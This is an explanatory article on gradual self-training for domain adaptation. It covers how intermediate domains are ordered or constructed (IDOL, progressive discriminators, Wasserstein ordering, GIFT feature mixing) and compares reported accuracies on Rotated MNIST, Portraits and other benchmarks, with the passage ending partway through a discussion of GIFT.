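# Constructing intermediate domains for gradual self-training when none are given

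## What does gradual self-training need that is usually missing?

Gradual self-training is a machine-learning method for keeping a classifier accurate while its data change. A classifier learns to sort inputs into classes by using examples that people have labelled, and it becomes less accurate when new inputs stop resembling those examples. For instance, sensors age, road conditions change, and the neural signals used by a brain-machine interface can drift within a day. Labelling new data each time is slow and expensive, while unlabelled data are usually cheap.

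A domain is a distribution of data. Domain adaptation uses labelled data from a source domain and unlabelled data from a target domain to train a classifier that is accurate on the target. Self-training is one of the simplest methods. A classifier trained on the source labels the target examples, and a new classifier trains on these pseudo-labels as if a person had written them, though many may be wrong. Going from source to target in one step like this is called direct adaptation.

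Gradual self-training needs intermediate domains, which are unlabelled data from distributions lying between source and target. It repeats self-training on each domain in turn, starting with the one nearest the source. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved the first useful error bound for the method and ran tests that later papers still copy. In one test, a classifier trained to tell girls from boys in American high-school portraits from 1905 to 1935 gets 98% right on other portraits from those years, but only 75% on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Direct adaptation raises accuracy on the later portraits from 75% to 77%, while working forward through the unlabelled portraits from the years between raises it to 84%.

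### The update rule

Write $\theta_0$ for the classifier that comes out of training on the labelled source data, and $S_1, \dots, S_T$ for the unlabelled samples in order, with $S_T$ from the target. The method then computes, for each $i$ from 1 to $T$,

$$\theta_i = \arg\min_{\theta'} \frac{1}{|S_i|} \sum_{x \in S_i} \ell\big(M_{\theta'}(x),\ \hat{y}_{i-1}(x)\big)$$

where $M_{\theta'}(x)$ is a candidate model's output on the example $x$, $\hat{y}_{i-1}(x)$ is the class that the previous model assigns to $x$, and $\ell$ is the penalty for disagreement. In words, each new model fits the previous model's labels on the next domain. Human labels enter only once, through $\theta_0$. In their experiments Kumar and colleagues also discard, at every step, the 10% of examples on which the current model is least confident.

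A model that trains on its own answers may not change at all, because it already agrees with every one of its pseudo-labels. Regularization and hard labels both help. Regularization limits the model in a way that keeps some distance between its decision boundary and the data. A hard label records only "class 1", where a soft label would record "class 1 with probability 0.7". On rotated handwritten digits, gradual self-training reached 83.8% accuracy with both, 45.8% without regularization, and 44.1% with soft labels instead of hard ones.

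### Why one jump fails

In a toy example, class A sits at position 0 on a line, class B sits at 4, and the classifier's boundary is at 2. After both classes drift right by 1.5, they sit at 1.5 and 5.5. The old boundary still labels both correctly, and retraining on those labels moves it to 3.5. After a second drift of 1.5, the classes sit at 3 and 7, and the boundary at 3.5 still separates them. Direct adaptation would instead pseudo-label this final data with the original boundary at 2. It would label both classes B, and nothing in the unlabelled target data would correct those labels.

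Kumar and colleagues construct a harsher case. A classifier with no errors on the source gets every target example wrong after two small shifts, and it still does after self-training on the target.

The toy case works because each drift, 1.5, is smaller than the margin, the distance of 2 between the boundary and the nearest data. The general smallness condition is that, within each class, one domain can be turned into the next without moving any example as far as the margin that the model enforces. Two further assumptions are that every domain along the way has some classifier that does well on it and that class proportions stay fixed.

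Smaller steps mean more rounds of self-training, though, and unless the classifier starts out perfect, each round can add pseudo-label errors. In the worst case that Kumar and colleagues construct, the errors grow exponentially with the number of steps. In *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2023) later proved a bound in which errors add up across steps instead of multiplying. The bound also depends on the total length of the path, so path length can guide the construction of intermediate domains. Accumulating errors remain a concern, and in *Confidence-Guided Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Heidarizadeh, Awad and colleagues center their analysis on measuring and limiting the pseudo-label error of each round.

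### Measuring how far a domain has moved

Defining "small" requires a measure of distance between distributions. This literature mostly uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that mass must move to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose a source has two equally weighted points, at 0 and 4, and a target has two, at 1 and 7. Pairing 0 with 1 and 4 with 7 gives moves of 1 and 3, an average of 2. Pairing 0 with 7 and 4 with 1 gives moves of 7 and 3, an average of 5. Splitting the mass between the two pairings gives an average between 2 and 5. So the Wasserstein distance is 2, and the first pairing is the optimal transport plan.

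The general definition has a parameter $p \geq 1$ that sets how heavily long moves count:

$$W_p(\mu, \nu) = \left( \inf_{\gamma} \int d(x, y)^p \, d\gamma(x, y) \right)^{1/p}$$

Here $\gamma$ ranges over all ways of pairing the mass of $\mu$ with the mass of $\nu$, and $d$ is the distance between two points. The example above uses $p = 1$. With $p = 2$, the same points give $\sqrt{(1 + 9)/2}$, about 2.24. As $p$ goes to infinity, only the longest single move counts, and the value approaches 3. Kumar and colleagues state their smallness condition using this limit, the strictest version, separately for each class. The analysis by He and colleagues covers every $p$, and they note that most applied work uses 1 or 2.

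### The test sets

Most papers on the subject use the same few data sets.

| Test set | Task | What shifts | Where the index comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotated MNIST | Recognise handwritten digits | Angle of the image | The experimenter sets the angle |
| Color-Shift MNIST | Recognise handwritten digits | Pixel values, from the range 0–1 to the range 1–2 | The experimenter sets the amount |
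| Portraits | Classify school photographs by gender | Appearance of pupils and photographs over the decades | Year of the photograph |
| Cover Type | Predict the type of forest from 54 features of a location | Terrain, with growing distance from water | Recorded distance to water |
| Office-Home | Recognise 65 kinds of everyday object | Style: art, clip art, product pictures, ordinary photographs | None |

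The index in the last column is the known position of an example or domain on the path from source to target. It follows time only in Portraits. In both MNIST sets, the experimenter creates the shift, so the true path is known exactly. For Cover Type, Kumar and colleagues chose to sort by distance to water, with the nearest 50,000 examples as the source, 400,000 in the middle, and the farthest 50,000 as the target. Office-Home has four separate styles and no scale that places anything between clip art and a photograph.

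Accuracies from different papers are not comparable because the experimental details vary. The 2020 version of Rotated MNIST turns digits by up to 60 degrees and shows each image at only one angle. He et al. stop at 45 degrees and use the same 50,000 images for the source and target. The Portraits collection runs from 1905 to 2013, but the usual split, from 2020, ends in 1973. It takes the first 2,000 images as the source, the next 14,000 as intermediate data and the next 2,000 as the target. The share of girls in the photographs also changes over the years, which violates the assumption of fixed class proportions.

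### What the 2020 experiments found

Kumar and colleagues compared four treatments of the same source classifier and included an "oracle" classifier as a ceiling. The figures are percentages of target examples classified correctly.

| Treatment | Rotated MNIST | Cover Type | Portraits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source classifier, unchanged | 31.9 | 62.8 | 75.3 |
| Self-training on the target only | 33.0 | 63.5 | 76.9 |
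| Self-training on all unlabelled data, pooled | 38.0 | 64.3 | 78.9 |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9 | 70.4 | 83.8 |
| Oracle | 91.5 | 79.6 | 92.3 |

Gradual self-training improves accuracy most on the digits. The amount of data does not explain this, because on Rotated MNIST direct adaptation had as many unlabelled target images as gradual self-training had intermediate ones. On the two real data sets, the method closes roughly half of the gap to the oracle, which is a solid but much smaller gain, and the Cover Type results vary a good deal between runs.

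To test whether direct adaptation does poorly only because self-training is a weak way to do it, He et al. compared gradual self-training on two intermediate domains with three established one-step methods that align source and target data directly. On Rotated MNIST, the one-step methods scored between 44.6% and 51.6%, against 61.6% for gradual self-training. On Portraits, they scored between 71.9% and 73.8%, against 77.0%. The best one-step method came within two points of gradual self-training on Color-Shift MNIST and scored 67.0% on Cover Type, against 66.9%. With only two intermediate domains, gradual self-training therefore had a clear advantage on two of the four datasets and little or none on the others.

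Another of the 2020 experiments is, I think, the most useful for anyone who wants to build intermediate data.

One experiment keeps the source and target angles of Rotated MNIST but replaces the intermediate rotations with 20 blends. The first blend holds 95% images at source angles and 5% at target angles, the next 90% and 10%, and so on until every image is at a target angle. Gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy, against 33.0% for direct adaptation. The average move from one blend to the next is 55/20, or 2.75 degrees of rotation, about the same as when every image turns a little at each step. But the longest single move is around 55 degrees. A small average distance between neighbouring domains can hide such large moves, and keeping most images at their old angles does not help a classifier trained at 5 degrees label an image at 55 degrees.

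Gradual self-training can fail even when the intermediate data are real, ordered and plentiful. When Kumar and colleagues extended Portraits to 20,000 intermediate images and a later target, the method's accuracy fell to 60.6%, compared with 56.5% for direct adaptation and about 50% for guessing.

### Two requirements, three situations

Gradual self-training originally assumed access to samples from distributions between source and target, and knowledge of how far each sample had moved from the source. *Gradual Domain Adaptation in the Wild* (Abnar et al., 2021) separates these two requirements and conjectures that the samples alone might be enough.

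The pooled row in the table above roughly indicates how much the second requirement matters. Pooling uses the same unlabelled data as gradual self-training but discards its order, which lowers accuracy by about 50 points on Rotated MNIST and by five or six on Portraits and Cover Type.

A separate problem arises when the samples exist but nobody has recorded the year, angle or other variable that would order them. Chen and Chao (2022) start from this situation in *Gradual Domain Adaptation without Indexed Intermediate Domains*, where the extra unlabelled data have not been divided into domains or put in sequence. Kumar and colleagues had already listed the problem as future work in 2020, asking whether one could learn which data points are similar and run gradual self-training on the result.

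In other cases, the order is known but there are too few intermediate domains. Sagawa and Hino (2022), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Normalizing Flows*, argue that this is usual in practice, and that gradual self-training then fails because neighbouring domains are too far apart. In experiments by He and colleagues, gradual self-training scored 50.3% on their Rotated MNIST with no intermediate domains, 61.6% with two and 75.5% with four. Going from none to four intermediate domains raised the score from 73.3% to 82.0% on Portraits, but only from 63.0% to 67.7% on Cover Type.

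The position of a single intermediate domain also matters. In *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) fixed the source at 0 degrees and the target at 60 and moved one domain between them. Their method, which learns a continuous movement between domains, did best with that domain near 30 degrees and worst with no intermediate domain. In *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025), an overlapping group of researchers varied the total number of domains from two to six on four data sets and also concluded that intermediate domains make adaptation more accurate and more stable.

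Gradual self-training is hardest when there is no intermediate data at all, only the source and target. Much of the literature excludes this case by definition. *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (2026) describes the standard setting as one in which researchers observe intermediate domains rather than construct them, and Huang and colleagues still assume an ordered chain in October 2026. Relying on given intermediate domains is often impractical for real images, as *Zero Shot Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation by Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) points out. In Office-Home, for example, someone with labelled clip art and unlabelled photographs has no intermediate images to sort and no partial sequence to fill in. The intermediate domains have to come from the source and target data themselves, or from outside knowledge of how the two differ.

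## How can unordered data be sorted into a sequence?

Suppose the school portraits from the middle of the century have lost their dates. Chen and Chao built the Intermediate Domain Labeler (IDOL) for this case. It takes the source and target data, plus one large unsorted set of unlabelled examples from between them. The user chooses the number of intermediate domains, and IDOL returns that many groups of equal size, in order. Any gradual method can then work through them.

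The ideal sequence is the one that makes the final classifier most accurate on the target, but searching for it directly is infeasible. Even 12 examples, split into three ordered groups of four, allow 34,650 sequences, and evaluating each one requires a full run of gradual self-training and target labels, which are unavailable. IDOL instead approximates the ideal sequence in two stages. It first gives every example a rough position between source and target. It then picks the groups one at a time, checking whether a classifier that adapts to each group retains what it learned before.

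### A rough position for each example

Chen and Chao compare four ways of scoring an example's position in the sequence. The simplest uses the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its top class. The unlabelled examples on which the source classifier is most confident become the first domain. The classifier self-trains on them, the most confident of the remaining examples become the second domain, and so on until none are left. This rule does not use the target, and it tends to select examples that are easy to classify, whether or not they lie near the source. For example, a round handwritten zero looks much the same rotated by 50 degrees as by 5.

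The next score uses both ends. It takes the features that the source classifier computes for each image and compresses them with UMAP, an algorithm that reduces data to a few dimensions while trying to keep neighbouring points close together. Writing $\gamma(x)$ for the compressed features of an example $x$, the score is

$$q(x) = \frac{\min_{t \in \text{target}} \|\gamma(x) - \gamma(t)\|}{\min_{s \in \text{source}} \|\gamma(x) - \gamma(s)\|}$$

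An example 6 units from the nearest target point and 2 units from the nearest source point scores 6/2 = 3. If the distances are swapped, the score is 2/6 = 1/3. Sorting examples from highest to lowest score therefore orders them from source to target.

A more direct approach is to train a second classifier, called a domain discriminator, to tell source examples from target examples regardless of their class. Its output on an intermediate example serves as the score for sorting. But the discriminator trains only on source and target examples, and neural networks give unreliable scores to inputs unlike their training data, which include most of the examples that need sorting.

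The progressive discriminator deals with this by sorting examples from both ends inwards. With $N$ intermediate examples and $K$ rounds, each round trains the discriminator, scores the remaining examples, and moves the $N/2K$ most source-like ones into the source set and the $N/2K$ most target-like ones into the target set. An example moved in round $k$ gets the score $1 - k/2K$ if it joined the source set and $k/2K$ if it joined the target set.

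With 12,000 images and three rounds, 2,000 images move to each side in every round. Images moved in the first round score 5/6 on one side and 1/6 on the other, those moved in the second score 4/6 and 2/6, and the last 4,000 all score 1/2. By the time the discriminator sorts the images in the middle of the range, it has trained on images close to them.

### Adapting there and back

Scoring examples one at a time doesn't account for whether they work together as a domain. After self-training on the group, the classifier must still be able to tell the classes apart in the next domain, and this can't be measured directly without labels.

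Chen and Chao measure a candidate's suitability as the next domain indirectly, through cycle-consistency. They adapt the current classifier to the candidate, then adapt the result back to the current domain. If the candidate was a good next step, the final classifier should give the current domain's data the same labels as the original classifier did.

In the earlier toy example, class A is at 0 and class B is at 4. One candidate for the next domain has examples at 1.5 and 5.5, and retraining on it moves the boundary from 2 to 3.5. The retrained classifier still labels 0 as A and 4 as B, which matches the earlier labels. Another candidate has examples at 3 and 7, and the original classifier labels both B. After retraining on only B labels, it labels everything B, including the example at 0. It then disagrees with the earlier labels on half of the current domain, so the first candidate is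 chosen.

In the notation used earlier, with $S_i$ for the current domain, $\theta_i$ for the model already adapted to it and $R_i$ for the examples not yet used, IDOL looks for

$$S_{i+1} = \arg\min_{S \subset R_i} \frac{1}{|S_i|} \sum_{x \in S_i} \ell\big(M_{\theta'_i}(x),\ \hat{y}_i(x)\big)$$

Here $\hat{y}_i(x)$ is the label that $\theta_i$ gives to $x$. The model $\theta'_i$ is the result of self-training $\theta_i$ on the candidate $S$ and then back on $S_i$. The formula needs no human labels, but without them it can only measure how well the two models agree, not whether their labels are right.

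Trying every subset $S$ is again impossible, so Chen and Chao replace the yes-or-no choice with a weight $q_j \geq 0$ for each remaining example. The weight multiplies that example's penalty during the forward training. Each update runs as follows:

1. Train the current classifier forward for a few steps on the weighted examples.
2. Train the result back on the current domain for a few steps.
3. Measure the disagreement $L$ with the earlier labels.
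4. Change each weight according to its effect on the disagreement, $q_j \leftarrow \max(0,\ q_j - \eta\, \partial L / \partial q_j)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

Examples that help preserve the earlier labels gain weight. After many updates, those with the highest weights become the next domain, and the search starts again on the rest.

This search is greedy because it fixes each domain before looking for the next and never goes back. It could choose examples that preserve the labels well but lie off the route to the target. Initializing the weights from the rough scores guards against that, which is why Chen and Chao call the second stage a refinement.

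The computation takes little time. On Portraits, training the plain discriminator took about 4 seconds on one consumer graphics card, UMAP took about 20 seconds on a CPU, and refinement took about 44 seconds for each of seven domains, or roughly five minutes in all.

### How close the sorted data come to a recorded index

The next table shows target accuracy after gradual self-training on each ordering, before and after refinement. For comparison, the unadapted source classifier gets 31.9% and 75.3%.

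| Initial order | Rotated MNIST | Refined | Portraits | Refined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 39.5 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 82.5 |
| Classifier confidence | 45.5 | 62.5 | 79.3 | 83.6 |
| Distance ratio after UMAP | 72.4 | 82.4 | 81.9 | 85.2 |
| Discriminator | 82.1 | 86.2 | 82.3 | 85.1 |
| Progressive discriminator | 85.7 | 87.5 | 83.4 | 85.5 |
| Recorded angle or year | 87.9 | 93.3 | 83.8 | 85.8 |

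On the digits, the progressive discriminator alone recovers about 96% of what the recorded angles provide. The rough order matters a great deal, because refinement improves every ordering but still leaves a random one at 57.5%.

Portraits is a much weaker test of sorting than the digits. Ordering the photographs by their recorded years improves on the unadapted classifier by 8.5 points, and random order gives 5.8 of those points, or about two thirds. On the digits, random order gives about a seventh of the gain (7.6 points out of 56). Each random group mixes all the years, so the sequence is not gradual, and most of the improvement on Portraits therefore seems to come from extra unlabelled photographs and repeated rounds of self-training. The recorded years beat random order by 2.7 points, and the random-order result has a margin of plus or minus 1.8.

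The better orderings are hard to tell apart on Portraits. After refinement, the distance ratio and the methods that outperform it all score between 85.1% and 85.8%, with error margins of up to 1.3 points. The paper's supplement also reports 82.3% for the unrefined progressive discriminator, while the main results report 83.4%. The lower figure equals the plain discriminator's, so the benefit of progressive training is clear only on the digits.

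A recorded index does not necessarily give the best order. Refining the order given by the recorded rotation angle raises accuracy on the digits from 87.9% to 93.3%. Chen and Chao attribute the gain to slanted handwriting. A "1" in the original collection may already lean by several degrees before the experimenter rotates it, so the recorded angle may differ slightly from the digit's actual angle.

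Years are a rough guide to portraits for similar reasons. Hairstyles, fashions, glasses and the curve of people's smiles all change over the decades, but two pupils in the same year can differ in all of them. IDOL's refined sequence has a correlation of 0.727 with the years. Target accuracy rises steadily when gradual self-training follows this sequence, but goes up and down from step to step when it follows the years. Chen and Chao suggest that these features change more smoothly along their sequence than along the years, which is plausible, but they did not measure the features. IDOL's final accuracy is 85.5%, against 83.8% for the unrefined years, but this advantage disappears when the years get the same refinement.

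Refinement also slightly evens out the class sizes within each domain. On the digits, the largest class in a domain averaged 1.33 times the size of the smallest before refinement and 1.23 times after. On Portraits, the ratio fell from 1.27 to 1.25. Sorting by appearance can easily concentrate one class in one domain, which would break the assumption of fixed class proportions.

Chen and Chao tuned IDOL's settings on held-out target images, which gives the method an advantage it would not have without target labels. They left the self-training settings unchanged, so the comparison between orderings is otherwise fair.

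### Missing, noisy and irrelevant data

Real-world unsorted data will rarely fill the gap between source and target as neatly as rotated digits do. Several of Chen and Chao's tests deliberately damage the data.

In one test, the intermediate digits cover angles from −30 to 90 degrees, although the source lies at 0–5 degrees and the target at 55–60. Following the recorded angles takes the classifier in the wrong direction from the source at one end and past the target at the other. Accuracy falls to 77.0%, and refinement raises it to 81.3%, still well below the 87.9% with clean data.

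Sorting methods generally struggle with examples that fall outside the range between source and target. If the source digits are rotated by 60 degrees and the target digits by 0, a digit rotated by 70 degrees strongly resembles the source, so IDOL may include it even though it doesn't lie between the two domains.

Accuracy also depends on the amount of intermediate data. With only 30% of it, correctly indexed, accuracy drops by 14% on the digits and by 5% on Portraits. When Chen and Chao add back more of the data with random indexes, accuracy falls further on the digits but rises slightly on Portraits, which fits the finding that order matters less there. When IDOL assigns the indexes, accuracy improves steadily on both data sets as more data are added.

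The hardest test uses photographs that were not collected to serve as intermediate domains. The source is CIFAR10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, and the target is STL, a similar set. STL comes with a large unlabelled set drawn from ImageNet, a much broader image collection, and many of those pictures show none of the ten classes. Chen and Chao discard the 80% of these pictures on which the classifier is least confident and sort the rest.

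| Treatment | Accuracy on STL |
| --- | --- |
| Source classifier, unchanged | 76.6 |
| Self-training on the target, better of two learning rates | 75.1 |
| Self-training on target and unlabelled set, pooled | 61.1 |
| Gradual self-training, ordered by confidence | 77.1 |
| Gradual self-training, ordered by IDOL | 78.1 |

Pooling the unlabelled pictures seriously harms the classifier. On data like these, the main benefit of sorting is avoiding that harm. The gain over leaving the classifier alone is only 1.5 points, and IDOL beats simple confidence ordering by only one point.

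### When the groups are known but their order is not

Often the groups are known, for instance because examples come from the same hospital or batch, and only their order is missing. This is an easier problem. Chen and Chao shuffled the correctly grouped domains, sorted them by the average score of their members, and recovered the original order perfectly.

The order of the domains also matters for recent methods. Huang and colleagues scrambled the domains for their flow-based method and recorded these accuracies. The last row comes from a separate experiment in the same paper.

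| Order of the domains | Rotated MNIST | Color-Shift MNIST | Portraits | Cover Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 97.0 | 99.2 | 87.6 | 76.1 |
| Some neighbours swapped | 95.6 | 98.0 | 85.4 | 74.0 |
| Random | 92.8 | 94.7 | 81.7 | 70.5 |
| Reversed | 90.7 | 92.6 | 79.8 | 69.2 |
| No intermediate domains | 92.6 | 94.7 | 80.9 | 71.6 |

Huang and colleagues found that putting the intermediate domains in random order gives almost exactly the same accuracy as having none, and that reversing the order is worse than having none. Chen and Chao found that random order kept most of the benefit on Portraits. The results probably differ because Chen and Chao shuffled single photographs, so every group contained some from near the source, whereas Huang and colleagues shuffled whole domains, so the first step could be the longest. However, the two papers also use different adaptation methods,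 which may have contributed to the difference.

Swapping neighbours lowers accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points, so an estimated order can be slightly wrong and still be useful. IDOL's sequences vary between runs by about as much as such a swap. Over ten runs, the position of a typical image varied by roughly one place in a sequence of 19 steps on Rotated MNIST, and by less than half a place in seven on Portraits.

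The simplest way to order whole domains is to sort them by their distance from the source. In *Enhancing Continuous Domain Adaptation with Multi-Path Transfer Curriculum*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) compute the Wasserstein distance from the source to every candidate domain, drop any candidate farther away than the target, and sort the rest from near to far. They justify this order with an error bound that grows with the sum of the distances between consecutive domains. Visiting a far domain before a near one increases this sum and loosens the bound. They apply the method to brain scans from patients of different ages, battery measurements and rotated digits.

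However, distance from the source does not indicate direction. Suppose the source is at 0 on a line, the target at 10, and the candidates at −4, 3, 5 and 12. The rule drops 12 and orders the others as 3, −4, 5. The path from source to target is then 24 units long, whereas a path through only 3 and 5 would be 10. A score that compares each domain with both ends, as IDOL's discriminator does, is less prone to this mistake but can still make it, as with the 70-degree digit.

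A single scale from source to target may also be too simple, because domains can differ in several ways at once. *Continuously Indexed Domain Adaptation* (2020) uses an index of one or more dimensions for every example, when one is available. *Domain-Indexing Variational Bayes* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) infers the index from the data.

Their model gives each example $x$ a short list of numbers $u$, which describes its local circumstances, and each domain a position $\beta$. It also computes an encoding $z$ of the example, from which it predicts the label $y$. A good index, by their definition, maximises

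$$I(x;\, u, \beta, z) + I(y;\, z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(\beta;\, z) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term makes the three variables together retain as much of the example as possible, and the second makes the encoding useful for predicting the label. The constraint keeps every trace of the domain's position out of the encoding. Whatever distinguishes one domain from another therefore has to go into the index.

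To find the positions, the model collects the $u$ values of each domain, computes a Wasserstein distance between every pair of domains, and places the domains in a low-dimensional space so that the distances between them match the computed ones as closely as possible. A neural network then adjusts the positions. Meanwhile, a discriminator predicts the domain from $z$, and training changes the encoding until the predictions fail.

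The benefit is very large on synthetic data. On Circle, a set of 30 domains arranged along an arc, Xu and colleagues report 94.3% accuracy, against 60.1% for the best competing method. Results on real data are more mixed. When a model with labels for six western American states predicts temperatures in 42 eastern ones, adaptation lowers the mean squared error from 4.58 to 2.50. The inferred positions of the states follow their latitude and longitude, which the model never receives. On photographs of cars, accuracy is 43.9%, only 1.1 points above the best competing method.

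The 30 domains of car photographs combine five viewpoints with six years of manufacture. Their map still gives similar positions to domains with the same viewpoint or year. It also places front views near rear views, and views from the front corner near views from the rear corner. A single ordering could not represent all of these relationships.

In *Bayesian Domain Adaptation with Gaussian Mixture Domain-Indexing*, Ling, Li and colleagues extend the model to domains that fall into clusters. Xu and colleagues assume beforehand that all positions come from one bell-shaped distribution. The newer method uses a mixture of several such distributions and infers the number from the data.

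Neither kind of map is yet a sequence for gradual self-training. Xu and colleagues use the index to learn features that look the same in every domain, so adapting step by step would still require choosing a route across the map. Their method also needs a domain label for each example, and they leave inferring groups and positions together to future work.

Other methods find the groups but don't order them. In *Inferring Latent Domains for Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2021), for example, a side branch of the network estimates how likely each input is to belong to each of several hidden domains. IDOL remains unusual in producing both the groups and their order from a single unsorted set.

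*Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* takes the sequence as given, while Huang and colleagues suggest estimating an order first when the recorded one is noisy.

### Does confidence sort the data by itself?

*Gradual Domain Adaptation in the Wild* proposes that self-training orders the data on its own, which would make a separate sorting method unnecessary. When the target data contain both mildly and severely shifted examples, a classifier should be most confident on the mild ones. If each round of self-training keeps only the confident examples, the classifier learns from mild shifts first, becomes confident on somewhat larger ones, and gradually progresses to the most severe. The paper calls this an implicit curriculum.

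Abnar and colleagues tested the idea by distorting CIFAR10 pictures. For translation, they shifted pictures by between zero and half their width, counting half the width as 100%. The table compares one round of self-training with five rounds of confidence-filtered self-training, at 1,000 training steps in total.

| Target pictures | Source classifier | One round | Five rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
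| Translated by 0–100% | 55.1 | 67.6 | 80.8 |
| Translated by 50–100% | 26.2 | 42.1 | 65.8 |
| Scaled by varying amounts | 55.9 | 55.8 | 57.8 |
| Rotated by 55–60 degrees | 38.0 | 40.6 | 39.6 |
| Blurred, all to the same degree | 35.1 | 35.5 | 31.1 |

The translation results support the hypothesis well. Five rounds of self-training beat one by 13 points when the target includes small shifts, and by almost 24 points when the smallest shift is 50%. In the second case, the classifier starts far lower and ends 15 points lower because the mildest examples are missing. Abnar and colleagues also tracked accuracy and confidence for each amount of translation, and both rose first on slightly shifted pictures and later on those shifted far. This is direct evidence that the classifier followed a graded order it had not been given.

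Repeated rounds do not help when the target data has no gradation. Every blurred picture has the same amount of blur, and after five rounds the classifier is less accurate than it was without any adaptation. Adding more rounds of fixed length improved results on translated pictures but worsened them on blurred ones.

The scaled pictures fit this pattern less well. They vary in the size of the shift, yet four extra rounds add only 2 points. Evidently, sorting by confidence does not always produce a gradual sequence, even when the data include examples of every degree of shift.

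IDOL's results support the same conclusion more strongly. Rotated MNIST has unlabelled digits at every angle between source and target, as the hypothesis requires. Ordering them by confidence gives 45.5% accuracy, only 6 points better than random order, whereas ordering them by their recorded angles gives a 48-point improvement. On Portraits, ordering by confidence does slightly worse than random order, but the difference is within the margin of error.

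The two procedures use the data differently. IDOL's confidence ordering uses each example in only one domain, while repeated self-training scores and labels all the target data again in every round, so an example that got a wrong label early can get a better one later. The tests also differ. IDOL's final classifier is tested only on digits at 55 to 60 degrees, while the broader translation test also includes pictures that have barely moved. These differences may explain some of the gap between the papers' results, but no experiment runs both procedures on the same data.

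Still, the stronger claim, that intermediate samples suffice without any record of how far each has shifted, holds for translation but not in general. For rotation, confidence orders the data poorly, while a discriminator that uses both the source and target domains reaches 85.7% on the same data. The samples therefore contained information about their order, most of which the confidence scores did not capture.

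Results on natural shifts offer the hypothesis little further support. Abnar and colleagues compared one round with several on four image collections. Accuracy changed by less than a point on office objects (77.2% to 77.1%), satellite images (53.0% to 53.9%) and tissue slides (96.2% to 96.6%). It rose from 41.7% to 44.8% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of everyday objects. The drawings probably range from near-photographic to very abstract, but nobody has measured the order in which the classifier learned them.

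Later methods select examples more deliberately. *SIDE* (2023) works when the source data are no longer available. It repeatedly selects the target examples whose features are closest to a set of prototypes and uses them as an intermediate domain in place of the missing source. *Gradual Domain Adaptation for Graph Learning* (2025) applies a similar idea to networks of linked items. It builds each intermediate domain by selecting new items and giving older ones less weight, aiming to choose items that the current model can label accurately.

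All of these methods select from existing examples. If every target picture has the same heavy blur, there are no lightly blurred ones to select, however good the score is. On such pictures, Abnar and colleagues created the missing steps by mixing source and target features and reached 54.5% accuracy, compared with 31.1% for repeated self-training.

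## Can intermediate examples be made by mixing source and target?

Constructing intermediates between source and target predates gradual self-training. In *Domain Adaptation for Object Recognition*, Gopalan, Li and Chellappa (2011) interpolated between subspaces instead of examples. A subspace here is the few directions along which a data set varies most. If source images vary mainly along one line and target images along another at 60 degrees to it, the halfway subspace is the line at 30 degrees. Their method samples several subspaces along the shortest path between the source and target subspaces, projects the source examples onto them, and trains a classifier on the projections.

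Gong, Shi and colleagues (2012), in *Geodesic Flow Kernel for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, avoid choosing which subspaces to sample by using all of them. If $\Phi(t)$ is the subspace a fraction $t$ of the way along, they measure the similarity of two examples as

$$\int_0^1 \big(\Phi(t)^\top x_i\big)^\top \big(\Phi(t)^\top x_j\big)\, dt$$

which has an exact solution. With webcam pictures as the source and a general photo collection as the target, accuracy was 16.1% on the original features, 21.7% with sampled subspaces and 27.2% with the integral. Neither method retrains step by step. The intermediate subspaces only supply features that suit both domains.

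The other ancestor is mixup, which averages pairs of training examples and their labels. A picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". *mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method to make ordinary classifiers behave more smoothly between training examples. It cut one network's error on CIFAR10 from 5.6% to 4.2%. *Manifold Mixup* (2018) applies the same averaging to a network's internal features.

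### How GIFT works

GIFT, short for Gradual Interpolation of Features toward Target, turns this averaging into a sequence. It is the method that *Gradual Domain Adaptation in the Wild* proposes for cases with no intermediate data. It mixes the features of a source example and a target example,

$$z = (1-\lambda)\, z_{\text{source}} + \lambda\, z_{\text{target}}$$

and raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 during training. Two copies of the network take part, a teacher that assigns labels and a student that learns from them. Both start as the source classifier. Each training step runs as follows:

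1. Draw a batch of source examples and a batch of target examples. The student computes the source features and the teacher computes the target features.
2. Let the teacher pseudo-label the target examples, and give each source example a target partner of the same class.
3. Mix each pair at the current $\lambda$.
4. Pass the mixed features through the teacher's remaining layers to get a label for each mix.
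5. Keep the mixes on which the teacher is most confident and train the student on them. Confidence is the gap between the teacher's highest and lowest class scores.

After a fixed number of steps, the student replaces the teacher and $\lambda$ increases. The first round uses pure source features, and the last is ordinary self-training on the target. The human labels on the source examples help choose which examples to pair, but the teacher always labels the mix. Abnar and colleagues mix at the input and in the first two layers above it, and add a penalty that keeps the student's weights close to their starting values.

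When Kumar and colleagues blended source and target in 2020, some images went all the way from source to target in one step. GIFT instead moves every example a little at each step. If two paired examples are a distance $d$ apart in feature space, raising $\lambda$ by 0.05 moves their mix by $0.05d$, so even the largest single move is small.

### Why partners need the same label

In the earlier toy example, the source classes A and B sit at 0 and 4 and the target classes at 3 and 7. If each source example has a partner of its own class, the halfway mixes lie at 1.5 and 5.5, exactly where the real intermediate classes were. If each partner comes from the other class, A's mix is halfway between 0 and 7 and B's is halfway between 4 and 3, so both land on 3.5. A mix of two classes has no correct label, but the teacher still has to give it one. With ten equally common classes, random pairing mismatches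 nine pairs out of ten, and Abnar and colleagues found that random pairing without labels does worse.

They tried two remedies. The first, Sinkhorn matching, is an iterative algorithm that approximates the best way to pair up a whole batch, judged by the distance between features and whether the labels agree. The second picks a random target example with the right pseudo-label. It needs much less computation and works about equally well, but the published results use Sinkhorn matching.

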